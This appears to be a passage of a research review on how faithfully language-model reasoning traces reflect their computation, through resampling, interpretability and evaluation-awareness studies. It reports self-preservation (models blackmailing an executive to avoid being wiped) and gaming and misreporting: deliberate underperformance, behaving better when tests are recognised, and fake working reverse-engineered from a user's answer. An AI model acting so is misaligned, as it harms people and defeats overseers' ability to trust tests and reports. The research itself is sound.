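Du and colleagues' resampling method, described earlier, lacks the filter in step 3. The filter matters because a model often writes the same idea again after it is cut. Suppose a plan leads to the right answer 90% of the time, any other plan does so 30% of the time, and 60 of the 100 new continuations repeat the original plan. Without the filter, the success rate after the cut is 66% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%), so the plan seems to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points when it actually raises it by 60.

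Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces on ten mathematics problems, each of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in an average trace takes about 14,400 continuations. This is practical for research but not for monitoring an agent as it works.

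One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply.

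Lanham and colleagues' older truncation test doesn't detect the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because at that point the model has chosen a better approach but hasn't yet done the calculation. Across the traces, truncation ranked calculations as the most important kind of sentence, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. The two rankings are compatible, because a calculation can be essential to the answer and still be almost inevitable once the model has chosen a plan.

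Bogdan and colleagues also looked for these links inside the model by blocking it from using one sentence and measuring how much its predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, given the noise and the differences between the measures. The correlation is still too weak for either method to replace the other, and blocking a sentence also puts the model in a situation that doesn't occur in normal use.

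*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) later used the method to study why a prompt improved models' accuracy on logic problems with premises that contradict what they know. The prompt made the models acknowledge the false premises first. With it, the most influential sentences shifted from recalled facts and expressions of doubt to plans and calculations. This fits the paper's explanation that the prompt stops real-world knowledge from interfering, but the change in the text could be a result of better reasoning rather than its cause.

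### Self-preservation and blackmail

Resampling a sentence once doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may express the idea again later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) therefore resamples until the idea stays out of the whole trace, and defines the idea's **resilience** as the number of attempts this takes.

One study examined a staged scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and their traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader could infer from such sentences that a wish to survive causes the blackmail.

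Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. The KL divergence between the outcomes was about 0.001–0.003, where zero means no difference. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that would be a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

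This is good evidence that the sentences about survival did not cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence that the models had no survival motive, because the experiment removed those sentences but left the emails about the wipe in the prompt. The emails could produce such a motive without the sentences, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge when they warn that their measures don't cover what happens inside the model. The prompt also told the models to consider what their situation meant for their ability to keep pursuing their goals, which may be why they wrote about survival.

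The same study casts doubt on experiments with handwritten edits. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by people, taken from other models or copied from the same model's other traces had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning had a much larger effect when the model produced them at that point, and some kinds stopped blackmail completely. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use its trace. On Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task, the bias seemed to be in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

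### Influences that the text does not name

Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence a trace that never mentions it. Resampling can show where in the trace this happens. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint led the model to a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

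The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more of the trace was moved to a prompt without the hint. No single sentence contained an obvious error that the model would correct once the hint was gone. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

Macar and colleagues call this **nudged reasoning** and prefer this explanation to the idea that the model settles on an answer and then invents an argument for it. Their result supports this explanation for these cases, since the text moved the answer even without the hint. A researcher who searches one trace for a false step may therefore find nothing. Researchers can see the hint's influence only by comparing many traces, some written with the hint and some without.

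The same approach works for studying bias. When a small Qwen model judged résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, different names led to different sentences in its reasoning, such as remarks that the applicant was overqualified. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap between decisions about a Black woman and a white man. That share comes from a statistical model that was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The sentences weren't changed to test their effect, but the analysis gives researchers particular remarks to test.

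### Comparing the text with the model's internal features

Resampling cannot show that a trace describes the model's internal method, because a sentence may affect the answer in a way that has little to do with its meaning. Sometimes the text itself suggests that the trace and the method differ, as in an example from *Cot Is Not Explainability* where a trace gives the sum of 2 and 3 as 23 and then correctly compares 6 with 5. The 5 must have come from somewhere other than the written sum, but the text can't show where.

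Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such processes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million **features**. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a concept, such as Texas.
2. For one prompt, map which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the next word.
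3. Group related features and predict what would happen if one group were weaker or absent.
4. Make that change in the original model and see whether the prediction holds.

For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model took an intermediate step it never wrote down.

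The best-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation concerns 36 + 59. One group of features represented an estimate that the sum was near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The explanation describes a valid way to add, but the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. However, the model gave this explanation after its answer, so it did not use the explanation to reach that answer. A model that writes out the carrying before answering can read those steps and use them. The example shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not that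 arithmetic written out in a trace usually misdescribes it.

Another of their examples is closer to a misleading trace. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but its features showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for this division made the model less likely to write 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the written working changed to match. On an easier problem using the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested.

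Anyone can change the suggested answer and see the model's working change to match, without access to the model's features. The internal evidence also shows that the model used division by 5. It doesn't explain why the model relied on the user's answer, because the maps don't show why a model attends to one part of the prompt over another.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that in the cosine case they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Li and colleagues searched for a compact mechanism behind deference to an expert and found none. Failing to find a conflicting mechanism is therefore poor evidence that a trace is accurate.

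### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Models increasingly write that they may be in a test. If recognizing a test makes them behave better, test results overstate how safe the models are, so researchers have tried to measure this effect.

Statements in a trace that a scenario looks like a test are already useful as evidence that the model can recognise one. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that recognition partly explained the model's low deception rates. Willison quotes Anthropic's decision to withhold full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so. In both cases, a serious possibility that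 the statements had changed the model's behaviour was enough reason for caution, even without proof.

The simplest method is to count statements in the traces. A second model marks the traces that mention being tested, and researchers compare behaviour in those runs with the rest. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found somewhat less bias in runs that mentioned a test. But such a difference doesn't show that suspecting a test changed the behaviour, because something else could cause both. For instance, a request that looks unusually dangerous could make a model both suspect a test and refuse.

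The count of test-awareness statements also depends on which text researchers read and how they group the statements. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* found more signs of test-awareness in the raw traces than in the summaries. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates statements that the user is testing the model's ability from statements that the user is testing its boundaries. With Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher after the first kind. A count that combines the two kinds could show no overall effect even if each went with a large change in behaviour.

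Counts from different studies of the same model can disagree too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that statements about being evaluated became common when the model learned from example answers, almost disappeared when it learned from preferences between answers, and returned with reinforcement learning. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that the rate after the first stage was similar to the rate after the second. The two studies used different benchmarks, but both found that reinforcement learning increased the statements.

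An experiment can change whether a model believes it is being tested. When *Value Leakage* added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation to test the model's behaviour, almost all the models mentioned testing more often and showed much less bias. This shows that the note changes behaviour, but not how much a model's own suspicion does, since an explicit note might simply act as a warning to be careful.

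The wording also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to write a special marker when it thinks it is in a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. The paper suggests this is because a deployed model could still be being evaluated.

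Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to weaken the model's recognition that it was being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, while the model worked, the researchers suppressed internal features related to evaluations, as well as patterns found by comparing prompts that called a scenario real with prompts that called it fictional. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

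A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* interprets this as what one would expect if the model had been behaving well because it recognised a test. That is plausible, but the suppressed features included one for "rationalism and AI safety". Weakening that feature might make a model behave worse without changing whether it thought it was being tested.

Feng and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations, using the open model QwQ-32B. They ranked neurons by how much their behavior differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the trace. They then held the highest-ranked neurons at the average level they had outside those sentences. In the main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of traces mentioned a test before this change, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed cut that share to at most 1.4%, while changing the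 same number of random neurons had little effect.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests when the researchers changed enough of these neurons. The loss of statements about being tested can't be the only cause, because refusals also fell on questions where the model mentioned no test before or after the change. On those questions, changing 30,000 of the neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons.

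Next, they preserved the part of the neurons' output that lies along a **refusal direction**, a pattern of activity associated with refusing. Mentions of tests stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals came back. The total fall divides into three parts:

| Part of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Reversed by preserving the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Remaining fall in runs that had mentioned a test | 4–10% |
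| Remaining fall in other runs | 39–47% |

Removing the statements could explain at most the second share, which is small enough to be due to chance. Recognising the test, whether or not the model writes that it has, can account for at most about half of the fall. The true figure may be lower, because the refusal direction probably doesn't capture everything that makes the model refuse. If the same overlap exists in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's experiment overstates the effect of recognising a test.

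In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a Python feature, more often when they seemed to be in a test. They then resampled the traces until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use, and another 65 points more often. So a model can behave differently in tests without writing about being in one. Because these models were trained to behave differently in tests, the experiment doesn't show how often other models do this.

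*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Its prompts led models to underperform on purpose, and the models discussed the evaluation in their traces. Replacing that reasoning with ordinary reasoning restored correct performance in 2,402 of 2,419 samples (99.3%). This shows that the written reasoning mattered, but the ordinary reasoning could also have supplied steps that led to the right answer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning a test.

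Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A model can refuse a request or add a type hint without reasoning about it, but deciding to fail and choosing convincing wrong answers takes some planning. If the text matters more when a task requires written reasoning, it should matter more for deliberate underperformance. Nobody has yet tested all of these behaviours in one model with one method.

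For current models, the best evidence suggests that recognising a test can change behaviour to varying degrees, but that writing the recognition down often has little further effect. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models and that its internal state largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the internal representation doesn't reliably predict how often a model will mention a test or how strongly its output will change. A rise in how often a model mentions tests is a reason to measure the effect on its behaviour experimentally, because the rise itself is a poor estimate of that effect.

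### What an incomplete trace is good for

Scientists can learn from a trace even if it doesn't list every influence. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* compares reading a trace with other ways of studying a model. Features often have unclear meanings, and a substitute network built from them only approximates the original. A trace is in ordinary language and is the same text the model reads as it continues, so scientists can study it without relying on an approximation.

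The essay also answers the objection that changing a trace often leaves the answer unchanged. In its example, a person is asked which language people speak in Paris. A machine takes over the person's voice, says that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets the person finish the sentence. A person who then says "French" contradicts the machine's words, but this doesn't make their normal explanations dishonest. Researchers who study a model's features face the same problem, because later parts of a network can compensate for a change to an earlier part, but they still study features.

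This is a convincing argument for using traces as evidence, but a less convincing one for studying them instead of the model's internal state, because even a perfectly faithful trace would not explain the computation inside each forward pass.

A readable trace is useful only as a source of hypotheses if the model could have done the relevant step in a single pass, the claim is about a cause, or the researcher has read only traces with the outcome of interest. All three apply to the coding agent's remark about effort. To test whether effort matters, a researcher could give the agent two versions of the refund task, one with a one-line repair and one that needs a rewrite, and resample the remark in each. If the easy repair makes deletions rarer but removing the remark does not, effort influences the agent and the remark is only a report of that influence. If removing the remark also makes deletions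 rarer, writing the comparison is part of how the agent decides.
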